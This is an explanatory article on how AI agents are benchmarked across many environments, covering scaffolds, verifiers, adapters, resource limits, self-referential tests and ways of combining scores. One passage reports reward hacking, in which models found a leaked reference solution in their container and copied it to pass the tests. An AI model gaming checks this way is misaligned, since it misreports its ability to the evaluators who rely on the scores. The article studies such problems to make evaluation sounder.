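# Measuring AI agents across many environments: shared tests, feedback loops and distorted scores

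## How AI agents are tested, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model together with software, called a scaffold, that lets it act over many steps. The model on its own takes in text and produces text. The scaffold turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file or clicking a link, then feeds the outcome back to the model and prompts it for the next action. Companies sell agents that repair software, answer customers and search the web. Developers and buyers compare these agents largely by their scores on benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an agent has solved each one.

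Benchmarks for language models used to consist of questions with answers to check, but agent benchmarks need much more infrastructure. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes a present-day task as a container (an isolated package of software that runs the same way on any machine) with a whole project inside it. The agent may make hundreds of tool calls there, and grading may need a second container.

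### One coding task, from bug report to leaderboard

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) assembled 2,294 coding tasks from twelve Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Each task began as a bug report or feature request that programmers later resolved by changing the code. One task concerns Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. A user had reported that a Sphinx extension misformatted the heading "Other Parameters" whenever the setting `napoleon_use_param` was on.

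The instruction is the text of that report. The environment, the setting in which the agent acts, is a copy of the Sphinx code from just before the repair. In other tasks it might be a website or a simulated shop. Harbor, a framework for running agent tests, stores each task as a folder. Its *Overview* lists the contents: the instruction, a recipe for building the environment, a test script and a reference solution. The agent is meant to use only the instruction and the environment.

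An evaluation harness is the software that runs the test. It starts a fresh environment, gives the agent its instruction, calls the grader and records the result. (Many authors also use "harness" for the scaffold, which causes a lot of confusion.) A rollout is one complete attempt by one agent at one task. Given the Sphinx issue, an agent would typically search the code for the faulty function, read it, edit it and perhaps run the program to see whether the edit worked. The attempt that Jimenez and colleagues printed in their paper was simpler. Their model, SWE-Llama, received the issue and the files that needed changing, and wrote a single patch, a list of lines to add and remove.

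The verifier, which can be a program, a model or a person, then decides whether the attempt solved the task. In SWE-bench, it is a program that applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group has at least one test that failed before the human repair and passed after it, so it checks for the repair itself. The second group, a median of 51 tests per task, checks that the rest of the software still works. The attempt passes only if every test passes. SWE-Llama had found the right function, but its patch made the function behave as if `napoleon_use_param` were always on. One test runs with the setting off, and it failed, so the whole attempt counted as a failure.

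What a verifier checks depends on the task. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may say it has booked the flight, but a good verifier checks the database for the reservation. When a program can't judge the result, such as the tone of a reply to an angry customer, the verifier is often another language model that applies written criteria.

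The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks solved. An agent that resolved 1,147 of the 2,294 SWE-bench tasks would score 50%. Since the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, evaluators usually run every task several times and have to decide how to combine the results. Suppose an agent solves a given task with probability *p* on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that all *k* succeed, written pass^k, is *p*^*k*. With *p* = 0.75 and three attempts, pass@k is about 98% and pass^k is about 42%. Pass@k may matter to a programmer who can throw away bad patches, but an airline whose customers each get one conversation should care about pass^k.

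A leaderboard ranks such scores. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of jobs that an agent carries out by typing commands at a computer terminal. In mid-2026, each row of the leaderboard for its version 2.1 paired a scaffold with a model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was first at 83.4% in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI, and fifth at 78.2% in a scaffold called Terminus 2. The top two scores differed by 0.3 percentage points, and each had a margin of error of about two points, so their order meant very little.

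### What a score belongs to

GPT-5.5 could appear twice on one list because a score always depends on the scaffold, the set of tasks and the budget as well as the model.

The scaffold matters because it sets the format in which the model must write its actions, how often the model may retry after an error, and when the attempt ends. A model that garbles the required format will fail tasks it could otherwise have solved, and a format that suits one model better might hurt another. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats every score as the property of a "complete model-harness-environment configuration", where "harness" means the scaffold. It runs every model in one common scaffold. This makes models easier to compare, but the results still depend on which scaffold the evaluators picked, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. Someone choosing a finished product would rather see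 each model in the scaffold its maker ships.

The set of tasks can also change while the benchmark's name stays the same. In August 2026, Terminal-Bench moved to version 4.0, dropping eight tasks and repairing nineteen, so a score of 80% on version 3.0 and a score of 80% on version 4.0 are results on different tests. Two of the eight tasks were dropped because they were saturated, meaning that all the latest models solved them on every attempt and the tasks no longer distinguished between models. The maintainers now number versions according to how each change affects old results. A change in the first number means that all agents must be run again, a change in the second means that the old rollouts must be regraded, and a change in the third means that the old results remain valid.

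An agent's budget includes the time, memory, computing power and money it can use. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a Terminal-Bench task that involves fitting a statistical model. Some language models start by installing many data-science packages, which works if the container has plenty of memory but otherwise crashes it before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need little memory. Depending on the memory limit, the task therefore tests whether an agent can work with limited resources or make good use of plentiful ones. Either is reasonable to test, but a percentage score alone doesn't show which was tested. Scores are also hard to compare when agents cost different amounts to run. *About HAL*, the introduction to a Princeton project that runs agents on many benchmarks, gives the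 example of an agent that is 1% more accurate than another but costs ten times as much. HAL's leaderboards therefore report cost next to accuracy.

### Why people wanted many environments

An agent can do well on one benchmark because its developers have fitted it to that benchmark. Researchers worried about this long before language models. In 2012, they usually tested a learning program on a handful of small problems, often ones they had set up themselves. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, argued that such tests could not establish general ability, and set three conditions for a better one. The environments should be varied enough to support a claim of generality, each should be interesting enough to resemble situations that might come up in practice, and an independent party should have made them, so that the experimenters' own ideas about what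 their program can do would not influence the test.

Games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, met all three conditions fairly well. Commercial studios had written over 500 of them for human players, without AI research in mind. The console gave every game the same controls and kind of screen. A program sent one of 18 joystick actions, received a picture of 160 by 210 pixels, and earned a reward that was usually the change in the game's score. This was an early evaluation surface, a common interface through which different agents attempt tasks from different environments. By 2015 the platform had helped make Deep Q-Networks, a learning method from the company DeepMind, well known. According to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), it was the first method to reach human-level control in a large fraction of the games.

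Language-model agents revived the goal of testing one agent across many environments, but made it harder to achieve. Separate teams built benchmarks for coding, web browsing, customer service and software tools, each with its own prompts, action formats and stopping rules. Atari games happened to share an interface, but for the newer benchmarks somebody has to write one, usually in the form of adapters, which are pieces of code that translate an existing benchmark into a shared format. Deployment is another reason to test across domains, because an agent at work has to pick the right tool from a large collection without being told what sort of problem it faces. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces that situation by putting the tools of every domain into one pool.

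Testing agents on many benchmarks is expensive, which has led to smaller composite tests. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* consists of 82 tasks distilled from 54 benchmarks. The coding index in Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* averages scores from three benchmarks, weighted equally.

### How a score can mislead

Benchmarks are useful because developers can work to improve their scores, but a measure becomes less reliable once people or systems optimise for it. This observation is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, and theorists have since given it several formal versions. Anthropic gives an example from its work on web search. If a team tests only whether its agent searches the web when it should, every change that makes the agent search more often will raise the score or leave it unchanged, and the team may end up with an agent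 that searches for almost everything. This can happen without anyone cheating, because the score was a fair sign of good judgement only until the team began to optimise for it. Anthropic addressed the problem by adding questions that the agent should answer without searching.

Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench is vulnerable to it because its bug reports and repairs are public on GitHub, and developers train models on large amounts of public code. A model that has seen the Sphinx repair might reproduce it from memory, and the verifier could not distinguish this from a repair the model had worked out. Jimenez and colleagues anticipated this and suggested drawing new tasks from issues more recent than a model's training data. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task selection from the benchmark,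 and *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives contamination as one of the reasons.

Reward hacking happens within a single attempt, when the agent gets a high score by satisfying the verifier without doing the intended task. While preparing Harbor-Index, its builders found that the FeatureBench benchmark had left a clean copy of the reference solution in the agent's container. The task was to write a software feature, but stronger models found the finished feature and copied it. The copied code was correct and passed the tests, but this gave no evidence that the models could write the feature themselves. Artificial Analysis now gives zero to otherwise passing attempts that its checks identify as reward hacking.

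The classic defence is to use held-out tasks, which evaluators keep away from developers and out of the training data. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their programs on five Atari games and then tested them on fifty others, drawn at random from the games that met their requirements. They wrote that researchers would ideally run the final test only once, with no chance to adjust the program afterwards. Each time developers change their agent in response to a held-out score, they learn a little about the hidden tasks, which makes those tasks a slightly weaker test. Anything on the public web may also end up in a language model's next round of training, so setting tasks aside for these models does little good unless the tasks stay private.

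### When a system enters its own test

Bellemare and colleagues wanted independent authors for their environments because they worried about bias from human experimenters. Agents can now do much of the work of building a test, which threatens that independence in another way. A benchmark is self-referential when its tasks, answers, grades or selection depend on the system being tested or on a closely related one.

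An AI system may help write the tasks used to test it. Anthropic encourages product managers and salespeople to contribute test tasks using Claude Code, its coding agent. This brings in people who know what customers need but cannot program. But if the team then tests an agent built on Claude, a version of Claude has helped write the test, and the test may lack the kinds of problem that Claude seldom produces.

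A model may supply the answers to a test. Human programmers wrote the reference repairs in SWE-bench, but a builder with a thousand questions and no answer key might ask a model to fill one in. Wherever the model is wrong, the key is wrong too. If the same model then takes the test, it will tend to repeat its mistakes and earn points for them, while a better model loses points for answering correctly.

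A model being tested may also grade the results. Zhu and colleagues tested several models, including Google's Gemini-3-Flash, which they also used as the judge on benchmarks that called for a language model to grade. As a sensible precaution, they compared its verdicts with those of humans. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, call this kind of arrangement a "recursive dependency" because the evaluation inherits any biases the judge has.

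A model may also determine which tasks are kept. To select hard tasks, Harbor-Index gave each candidate to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a total of 18 attempts, and discarded it if more than six succeeded. The models' weaknesses could therefore shape the test without any of them writing or grading anything at this step. This probably puts the three models at a disadvantage, because the remaining tasks are ones they did badly on. A new model with different weaknesses may look better by comparison than it would on a neutral selection. A Gemini-3-Flash auditor then removed tasks that seemed broken, before human reviewers made the final choice. The definition has to cover relatives as well because that auditor is closely related to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

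Self-bias is the advantage a model has on tests it wrote or graded, relative to an independent measure. It can be large, negligible or even negative. The benchmark score alone doesn't reveal it, so finding it requires a second measurement that the model did not help write or grade. Self-bias can appear without any optimisation, so it can distort even the first run of a new benchmark. The two problems occur together in a flywheel, a loop in which test results or usage records are used both to improve the agent and to create the next tests.

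## How one system tests many agents in many environments

Without a shared system, each agent needs separate code to connect to each benchmark. For 22 agents and 80 benchmarks, that would mean 1,760 connections. If every agent and benchmark connects to one shared system instead, only 102 connections are needed. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, describe this as reducing the work from O(*mn*) to O(*m* + *n*), where *m* is the number of benchmarks and *n* the number of agents. Harbor, a shared system of this kind, had about that many agents and benchmarks by May 2026.

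Separate connections also make results hard to compare. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) describe the evaluation harness behind HAL, the Princeton project. Before running it, they looked for earlier results for their chosen models on nine benchmarks. They found only two benchmarks on which four or more of those models had been run in the same scaffold.

HAL and Harbor are attempts at a shared measurement layer, meaning the evaluation surface, evaluation harness, records and scoring rules that several benchmarks share.

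### From task file to published score

A Harbor task folder contains a configuration file as well as the instruction, container recipe, tests and reference solution. According to Harbor's *Core Concepts*, this file sets how long the agent may work, how much memory and processing power the container gets, and whether the agent can reach the internet. These settings are part of the test. For example, internet access is on by default, and an agent could use it to look up the published fix for an old GitHub issue.

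The agent interface determines how the instruction reaches the agent and how the agent's actions reach the environment. Harbor supports two arrangements. Terminus 2, the Terminal-Bench team's own scaffold, runs outside the container and sends keystrokes to a terminal session inside it. Claude Code runs inside the container as an installed program, with the tools Anthropic built for it.

Each rollout gets a fresh environment, so that files from one attempt can't affect the next. In HAL, the environment can be a container or a virtual machine, and developers can skip isolation while debugging on their own computers. HAL also keeps the agent's environment separate from the software that sets up the benchmark, because old benchmarks often need old library versions that conflict with the agent's. Kapoor and colleagues cut evaluations from weeks to hours by running hundreds of virtual machines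 at once.

In Harbor, the verifier is a script that writes a number to a file, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. When Harbor averages these numbers, it counts a missing one as 0 unless the benchmark supplies its own rule, so a container that crashes before grading can lower the score just as a wrong answer does. The verifier normally runs in the same container the agent used, which is convenient, but the agent may have accidentally or deliberately changed that container. A task author can instead choose a separate container, and Harbor then copies in only the files that the task lists as outputs.

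The evaluation harness also keeps a log. HAL records every model call and labels it with the task it belongs to. Harbor has a common log format that lists each message, tool call, result, token count and cost, and it converts the native logs of several agents into this format. A log doesn't always show exactly what text the model was given, however. When Terminus 2 runs short of room for its conversation history, it writes a summary and continues from that. By default, the log still shows one unbroken conversation, but a setting splits it at each summary.

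Evaluators calculate an agent's cost by multiplying token counts by prices, but prices change. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, became 80% cheaper after its release. Kapoor and colleagues therefore compare agents by tokens as well as dollars. Providers also discount text they have recently processed. HAL's figures for one coding scaffold, SWE-Agent, ignored those discounts and so overstated its cost. On Harbor-Index, Terminal-Bench ran open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, through a service called OpenRouter. These models rarely got the discount inside Claude Code, and they appeared far more expensive there than in Terminus 2.

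The last part is the published record. HAL releases its logs along with its leaderboard. Harbor's registry identifies each task by a digest, a fingerprint computed from the task's files, so changing a single test changes the digest. Maintainers can also use the saved files to regrade old rollouts after correcting a verifier. Harbor copies the agent's recorded outputs into a new verifier container and runs the corrected tests there, without running the agent again. This works only if the new verifier uses a separate container and the old record includes every file the verifier needs.

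### Where the agent ends and the test begins

HAL, Harbor and General AgentBench all let one agent attempt tasks from many benchmarks, but they put the common interface in different places.

HAL wraps the whole agent in a Python function. The developer supplies this function, `run`, which takes the task inputs and returns a dictionary that pairs each task's identifier with the agent's answer. The benchmark supplies the task data, any files and the scoring procedure, and HAL handles everything in between. The developer decides what the function does, which might include calling several models, opening a browser or running code. This makes existing scaffolds easy to bring in, and Kapoor and colleagues mostly used ones that earlier researchers had built for particular benchmarks. The drawback is that two agents on the same leaderboard may have had quite different tools for the same task.

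In Harbor, an agent can have any internal design as long as it can work inside the container, and the verifier examines what it leaves there. This suits software tasks very well, but other benchmarks take more effort to adapt. MedAgentBench requires agents to act through web requests, so its adapter comes with a custom agent that reproduces them. Shi and colleagues also added benchmarks that had no environment, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. An agent answering those questions in Harbor can use tools and write files, so this is arguably a different test from the original, even though the questions are the same.

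*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* introduced General AgentBench, which standardises each tool call using the Model Context Protocol, a standard from Anthropic for connecting models to tools. Each of General AgentBench's seven source benchmarks runs as a server with its own tools. A central program, the Host, keeps a registry of every tool and its server, and presents all the tools to the agent as one collection. When the agent calls a tool, the Host forwards the call to the right server and returns the result in a common format.

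General AgentBench runs all its servers at once, whatever the task, so an agent with a web-search question can call a coding tool and get a valid but useless result. It allows this deliberately, to imitate real use. The setup also requires every agent to work through the Host's tool list. Claude Code could bring its own file-editing tools into a Harbor container, but not into General AgentBench.

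### Moving a SWE-bench task into Harbor

The Sphinx task from SWE-bench, in which a setting wrongly affected the "Other Parameters" heading, shows what an adapter has to do. The bug report becomes the instruction file. The container recipe installs the right version of Python and the libraries Sphinx needs, then adds the Sphinx code as it was just before the repair. The human-written repair goes into a script in the solution folder. The test script runs the benchmark's two groups of tests and writes 1 only if all of them pass.

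In the original benchmark, the model submitted a patch and the evaluation harness applied it. A Harbor agent edits the code directly in the container, so the adapter has to test the edited files instead. Everything that affects difficulty should stay the same. Common errors listed by Harbor include missing packages, changed file permissions, extra hints in the instruction, leaked solutions, looser numerical tolerances and different time limits.

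The first check uses an "oracle" agent, which has no model and just runs the reference solution. It must pass every task. A failure usually means the adapter is wrong, the container is broken or the original solution had a bug. If a benchmark has no reference solutions, Harbor asks contributors to write them with AI help. Contributors may reuse successful answers from agents they have tested, so models can end up supplying part of the test.

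The oracle check shows only that a task can be solved and that the verifier accepts one correct answer. An adapter could pass it and still make the task easier or harder for a real agent. Harbor therefore also requires a parity experiment, in which contributors run the same agent on the original and adapted benchmarks and compare the scores.

Running the same agent in both the original benchmark and Harbor can take some work. If the original already supports Claude Code or a similar agent, contributors can start at once. If it only sends prompts to a bare model, they have to add a suitable agent to a copy of the original. If it relies on its own agent, they have to rebuild that agent in Harbor. They also keep the agent's version, the dated model name, the prompts, the tools and the time limits the same on both sides. They then try 5 to 10 tasks on each side, do one full run on each, and finally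 do three. Doing all three runs on one side first would waste money if the other side had a bug.

Contributors report the mean score for each side with its standard error, an estimate of how far the mean might be from the true score. For *n* runs with scores *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and mean *x̄*, this is

√( Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² / (*n*(*n* − 1)) ).

In a made-up example, the three scores are 44.0, 45.5 and 46.1 on the original and 43.8, 45.0 and 45.6 on Harbor. The means are 45.2 and 44.8, with standard errors of about 0.6 and 0.5. But Harbor's rule for a match uses the ranges. The two sides match if neither side's lowest score is above the other's highest, which is true here.

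Repeated runs are necessary because the same agent can score differently each time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 rollouts on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words.

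With that much noise, the range rule is a fairly weak test, and the standard errors are more informative. Suppose run scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With three runs on each side, the rule would reject a perfect adapter one time in ten. It would detect a 1.5-point shift in the true score only about a quarter of the time, and a 3-point shift about 60% of the time. More runs can only widen the ranges, so the rule also becomes easier to satisfy as contributors collect more evidence.

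When scores don't match, Harbor's debugging guide suggests listing the tasks that the agent solved only on the original and those it solved only on Harbor. If the two lists are about equally long, chance is a likely explanation. If nearly all the tasks are on one list, the adapter probably has a fault.

Harbor's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives the results for the 500-task selection. Contributors first compared the original benchmark with an adapter for Terminal-Bench's older task format, then compared that adapter with Harbor's. Later they compared Harbor's results directly with a published leaderboard run.

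| Comparison | Scaffold | Model | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, then older adapter | Codex | o4-mini | 53.11 | 53.11 |
| Original, then older adapter | Terminus 1.5 | Claude Opus 4 | 66.4 | 66.4 |
| Original, then older adapter | OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.8 | 67.0 |
| Older adapter, then Harbor | Terminus 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0 | 68.6 |
| Leaderboard, then Harbor | mini-swe-agent | GPT-5-mini | 56.3 | 54.5 |

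Two pairs of scores agree to the last digit. The work of Bjarnason and colleagues suggests that independent runs of the same agent usually differ more than that, so luck probably helped. Harbor's score is lower in both comparisons that involve it. The 54.5 is a mean of three runs with a standard error of 0.7, while the leaderboard figure has an uncertainty of zero, which suggests a single run. A gap of 1.8 points could easily be noise, but these results don't rule out that Harbor's version is slightly harder. The last comparison also leaves out one task, which kept giving unusual results on Daytona, the cloud service that hosted the containers.

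Some faults get past all these checks. In the adapter for GAIA2, a benchmark set in a simulated world, the verifier waited for events that the adapter never triggered, so every attempt timed out, whatever the agent did. Shi and colleagues found this when human reviewers examined tasks that looked unusually hard.

### Memory and time limits

Even with a perfect adapter, the evaluator makes choices that affect scores. Anthropic noticed this in 2026, when its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of the tasks were failing because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

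The cause was the way Anthropic's computers enforced the recommended memory and processing power. Container software has separate settings for the amount it reserves for a container and the limit above which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The service behind the official leaderboard let containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

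Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from this strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks each time. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% when containers could use three times the recommended amount, and to 0.5% with no limit. Up to the threefold setting, the success rate did not change by more than chance would explain (*p* = 0.40), apparently because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway.

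Beyond that point, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, that would explain less than half of the gain. The rest must have come from agents doing things that the tighter limits had prevented, such as installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory. The total difference between strict enforcement and no limit was 6 points (*p* < 0.01), which is more than the gap between many adjacent entries on a leaderboard.

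The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. The effect was in the same direction for several Claude models, but Anthropic did not test other companies' models rigorously. Its staff also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because models respond more slowly when demand is high, but they did not measure this.

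Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the reserved amount of resources and the limit separately. It also recommends that readers distrust leads of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match. Harbor now lets evaluators reserve resources, cap them, do both or ignore the amounts the task specifies. By default, the company hosting the containers decides. Two teams that don't set this option themselves can therefore give their agents different resources even when they run identical task files.

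Time limits raise a similar problem. For Harbor-Index, Terminal-Bench first gave Claude, Gemini and GPT models 24 hours per task. It then set the limit at roughly 1.2 to 1.5 times the fastest model's run time, or three hours if every model failed. The reasoning was that users want an agent that is quick as well as correct. Under these limits, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro timed out on about 11% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 on 32%, and the open-weight models on 31% to 46%.

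The open-weight models took slightly fewer steps than GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but each step took longer. Even their successful attempts took a median of nearly 15 minutes, against 8 or 9. The evaluators reached most of these models through OpenRouter and the others through their makers' own services, so slow hosting may explain part of the difference. The same weights might score better on faster hardware.

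Terminal-Bench 4.0, by contrast, gives every task the same eight-hour limit, which frontier models now rarely or never reach. Its maintainers used Anthropic's method of starting with ample resources and then choosing a level that does not affect the results. This long limit is better for measuring whether an agent can do a task at all, while Harbor-Index's tighter limits are closer to what an impatient customer would experience.

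Tasks can also stop working properly even when nobody changes them. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page describes repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Some depended on outside software that had since changed, some allowed too few resources for valid solutions to finish, and others had instructions that did not match their tests. After the repairs, no task remained unsolved.

### Changing models and conflicting instructions

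Evaluators usually send requests to a model through an address called an endpoint. The company that runs the endpoint can change the model without changing the address. Together AI, a hosting company, did this on the day DeepSeek released an update to its R1 model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that results from before and after the switch come from two different models, even though they appear to come from one.

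A model can change between two requests in the same rollout. By default, OpenRouter could send one request to a provider that stored each of the model's weights in 4 bits and the next to a provider that used 8. The smaller format saves memory but makes the weights less precise. Evaluators who know about this problem can request a particular provider.

Companies also limit how many requests a customer may send. If an agent hits such a limit and its scaffold neither retries nor reports the error, the evaluation harness records a wrong answer. Running hundreds of rollouts at once saves time but makes this more likely. Matching the amount of reasoning across models is also hard. The software that HAL uses to contact models translated "high" effort into 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models, but OpenAI does not publish what "high" means for its own.

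The scaffold and the benchmark may also give the agent incompatible instructions. AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, instructs agents to return an empty answer if they can't find the information. One of HAL's scaffolds instructed them to return some answer and mark it as unsuccessful in a separate field. Some models followed the scaffold and wrote an explanation of why they had no answer. The verifier counted the explanation as a wrong answer, which lowered these models' scores even though they had correctly reported that they had no answer.

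AssistantBench also tells agents not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 followed this instruction so strictly that it sometimes withheld correct information it had found. Kapoor and colleagues think such advice belongs in the scaffold, where developers can adapt it to the model. This is debatable, since real customers tell agents not to guess, and an agent should be able to follow that instruction sensibly. The clash over the answer format, however, is simply a fault, which Kapoor and colleagues found by searching the logs.

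### One scaffold for every model, or each model's own

The hardest choice is which scaffold to use. Even a shared scaffold such as Terminus 2, which Harbor describes as a neutral test bed, can suit some models better than others.

Harbor-Index shows several ways this happens. Terminus 2 works only with text, so a model that can read images can't use that ability. Terminal-Bench compared tasks that a model solved in only one of two scaffolds. On tasks that depended on reading a picture, the alternative to Terminus 2 succeeded 12 times and Terminus 2 once. On other tasks, the split was about even, 37 to 39. Terminus 2 also makes models write each action in JSON, a strict text format. The open-weight models made formatting errors in 7.3% of their rollouts, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did.

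The evaluators ran six open-weight models in both Terminus 2 and Claude Code, which allowed a cleaner comparison. The models solved 26 tasks in Terminus 2 and 28 in Claude Code, a negligible difference. But they made an average of 41 tool calls per rollout and took 19 minutes in Terminus 2, compared with 22.5 calls and 11 minutes in Claude Code. Similar scores can hide a large difference in effort, which might well have affected the scores if the time limit had been shorter.

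These six models also solved mostly different tasks in the two scaffolds. Of all the tasks they solved, they solved only 9% in both. Some of this difference comes from the agents' inconsistency on very hard tasks, since two runs in the same scaffold would also have had different results on many of them. A fair estimate of the scaffold's effect would subtract that variation first.

The common tool list in General AgentBench had larger effects. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* compares each model's scores with only the relevant tools and with all of them. GPT-5 fell from 60.9% to 47.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 48.4% to 45.0%, so GPT-5's lead shrank from 12.5 points to 2.1. Some models improved on search tasks because they could use tools from other benchmarks, such as one that searches the Hugging Face model library directly. GPT-5's fall matters to somebody who needs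 an agent that can choose among many tools, but the narrower test is a better measure of how well it writes code.

Letting each model use the scaffold its maker designed avoids these handicaps, but the scores then reflect the scaffold as well as the model. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page therefore reports results for pairs of models and agent tools. Models without their own scaffold are a further difficulty, because an open-weight model run in Claude Code, for example, uses software that Anthropic designed around a different model.

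Evaluators can't avoid the problem by choosing a good common scaffold either. Kapoor and colleagues tried two browser scaffolds on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. Claude models did better in BrowserUse, and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. An evaluator who had picked just one scaffold would have favoured one company's models, probably without realising it.

A sensible compromise is to run every model in both a shared scaffold and its maker's own. Shi and colleagues did this with eight models, using Terminus 2 as the shared scaffold. If one model beats another in both, the result is unlikely to depend on the scaffold. If the order changes, a buyer should look at the results from the makers' scaffolds, and a researcher comparing the models themselves should treat them as too close to rank. The extra runs are expensive. With three attempts at each task, the evaluation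 by Shi and colleagues used 226 billion tokens and more than $300,000 of computing.

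## How scores from different environments are combined

Suppose evaluators run two agents on a coding test, a web-browsing test and a customer-service test. Agent A scores 80, 40 and 40, and agent B scores 60, 55 and 55. B leads with an average of 56.7 to A's 53.3. The evaluators then add a second coding test, so similar to the first that both agents get the same scores on it. This test provides no new information about either agent, but it raises A's average to 60 and B's to 57.5, which puts A ahead.

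*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example with three agents, in which adding a minor variant of one task reverses the whole ranking. Combining many benchmarks carries the same risk, since several of them may test much the same skill.

### Averages and their weights

A weighted average gives agent *i* the score Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*s*ᵢⱼ, where *s*ᵢⱼ is its score on test *j* and the weights *w*ⱼ add up to 1. In a plain average of *n* tests, every weight is 1/*n*.

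If coding has a total weight of *w* in the example, A scores 80*w* + 40(1 − *w*) and B scores 60*w* + 55(1 − *w*), so A leads when *w* is above 3/7, or about 43%. With three tests, coding has a weight of 33%. The lead changes only because the copy raises that weight to 50%.

One remedy is to average within each domain first and then across domains. The two coding tests would share one third of the weight, and B would stay ahead. But someone has to decide which tests belong together, which is hard when two benchmarks have different names and formats but require the same skill. Some buyers may also want extra weight on coding. A company whose agents will spend half their time on code should prefer A, whether or not there is a second coding test.

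Plain averages also need scores on comparable scales. Scores might run to hundreds in one Atari game and millions in another, so evaluators often normalise each test first. A common formula is (*s*ᵢⱼ − minⱼ) / (maxⱼ − minⱼ), where minⱼ and maxⱼ are the lowest and highest scores any agent got on test *j*. With only two agents, the better one on each test gets 1 and the other gets 0. B therefore leads by 0.67 to 0.33, and adding the copy produces a tie. If evaluators divide by the best score instead, B leads by 91.7% to 81.8%, and adding the copy narrows the lead to 87.5% to 86.4%.

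Normalising scores also changes the weight of each test, because a raw point is worth more on a test with a narrow range. When the range comes from the agents that took part, adding one very weak agent can change the gap between two others' normalised scores. A fixed reference, such as a human score, avoids this.

### Ranking by votes

Evaluators can also ignore the size of the scores and count each test's ranking of the agents as a vote. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) call such benchmarks ordinal, and those that average scores cardinal. Most ordinal benchmarks use a win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that an agent wins. With *m* agents and *n* tests, agent *i*'s win rate is its number of wins divided by *n*(*m* − 1). B beats A on two of the three tests, but adding a copy of the test that A wins gives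 them two wins each.

Voting works well when tests use different scales, but the result can depend on which other agents are being ranked. Suppose we add two more agents, C and D, which each score 70, 30 and 30 on the original three tests. Both are worse than A on every test and beat B only at coding. A now wins seven of its nine comparisons and B wins six, so A takes the lead even though neither agent's scores have changed.

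The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that voting systems cannot avoid all such problems. Zhang and Hardt restate his theorem for benchmarks with at least three tests and at least three models. No method that uses only the tests' rankings, and that works for every possible set of rankings, can satisfy all of these conditions:

- No single test decides the overall ranking by itself.
- If every test ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
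- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tests order those two, so adding other models can't change it.

The win rate breaks the last condition, as C and D showed. Arrow's theorem does not cover plain averages, because they use the size of the scores. Adding C and D doesn't change the averages of A and B. But a plain average assumes that a point is worth the same on every test, which is often hard to justify.

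### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues wanted a method whose results would not change when copies were added. They set up a game between two players. One picks an agent and wants a high score, while the other picks a test and wants a low one. Both can choose at random, with probabilities *p*ᵢ for the agents and *q*ⱼ for the tests, so the expected score is Σᵢ Σⱼ *p*ᵢ*s*ᵢⱼ*q*ⱼ. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own probabilities. There may be several equilibria, so the method uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly. Agent *i*'s Nash average is Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ*q*ⱼ, its average score weighted by the test probabilities at that equilibrium.

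In the example, B scores at least 55 on every test, so the first player picks B. The second player avoids coding, B's best test, and divides the probability equally between the other two. The Nash averages are 40 for A and 55 for B. Adding a copy of the coding test doesn't change these averages, because the copy also gets zero weight. The drawback is that A's excellent coding score doesn't count.

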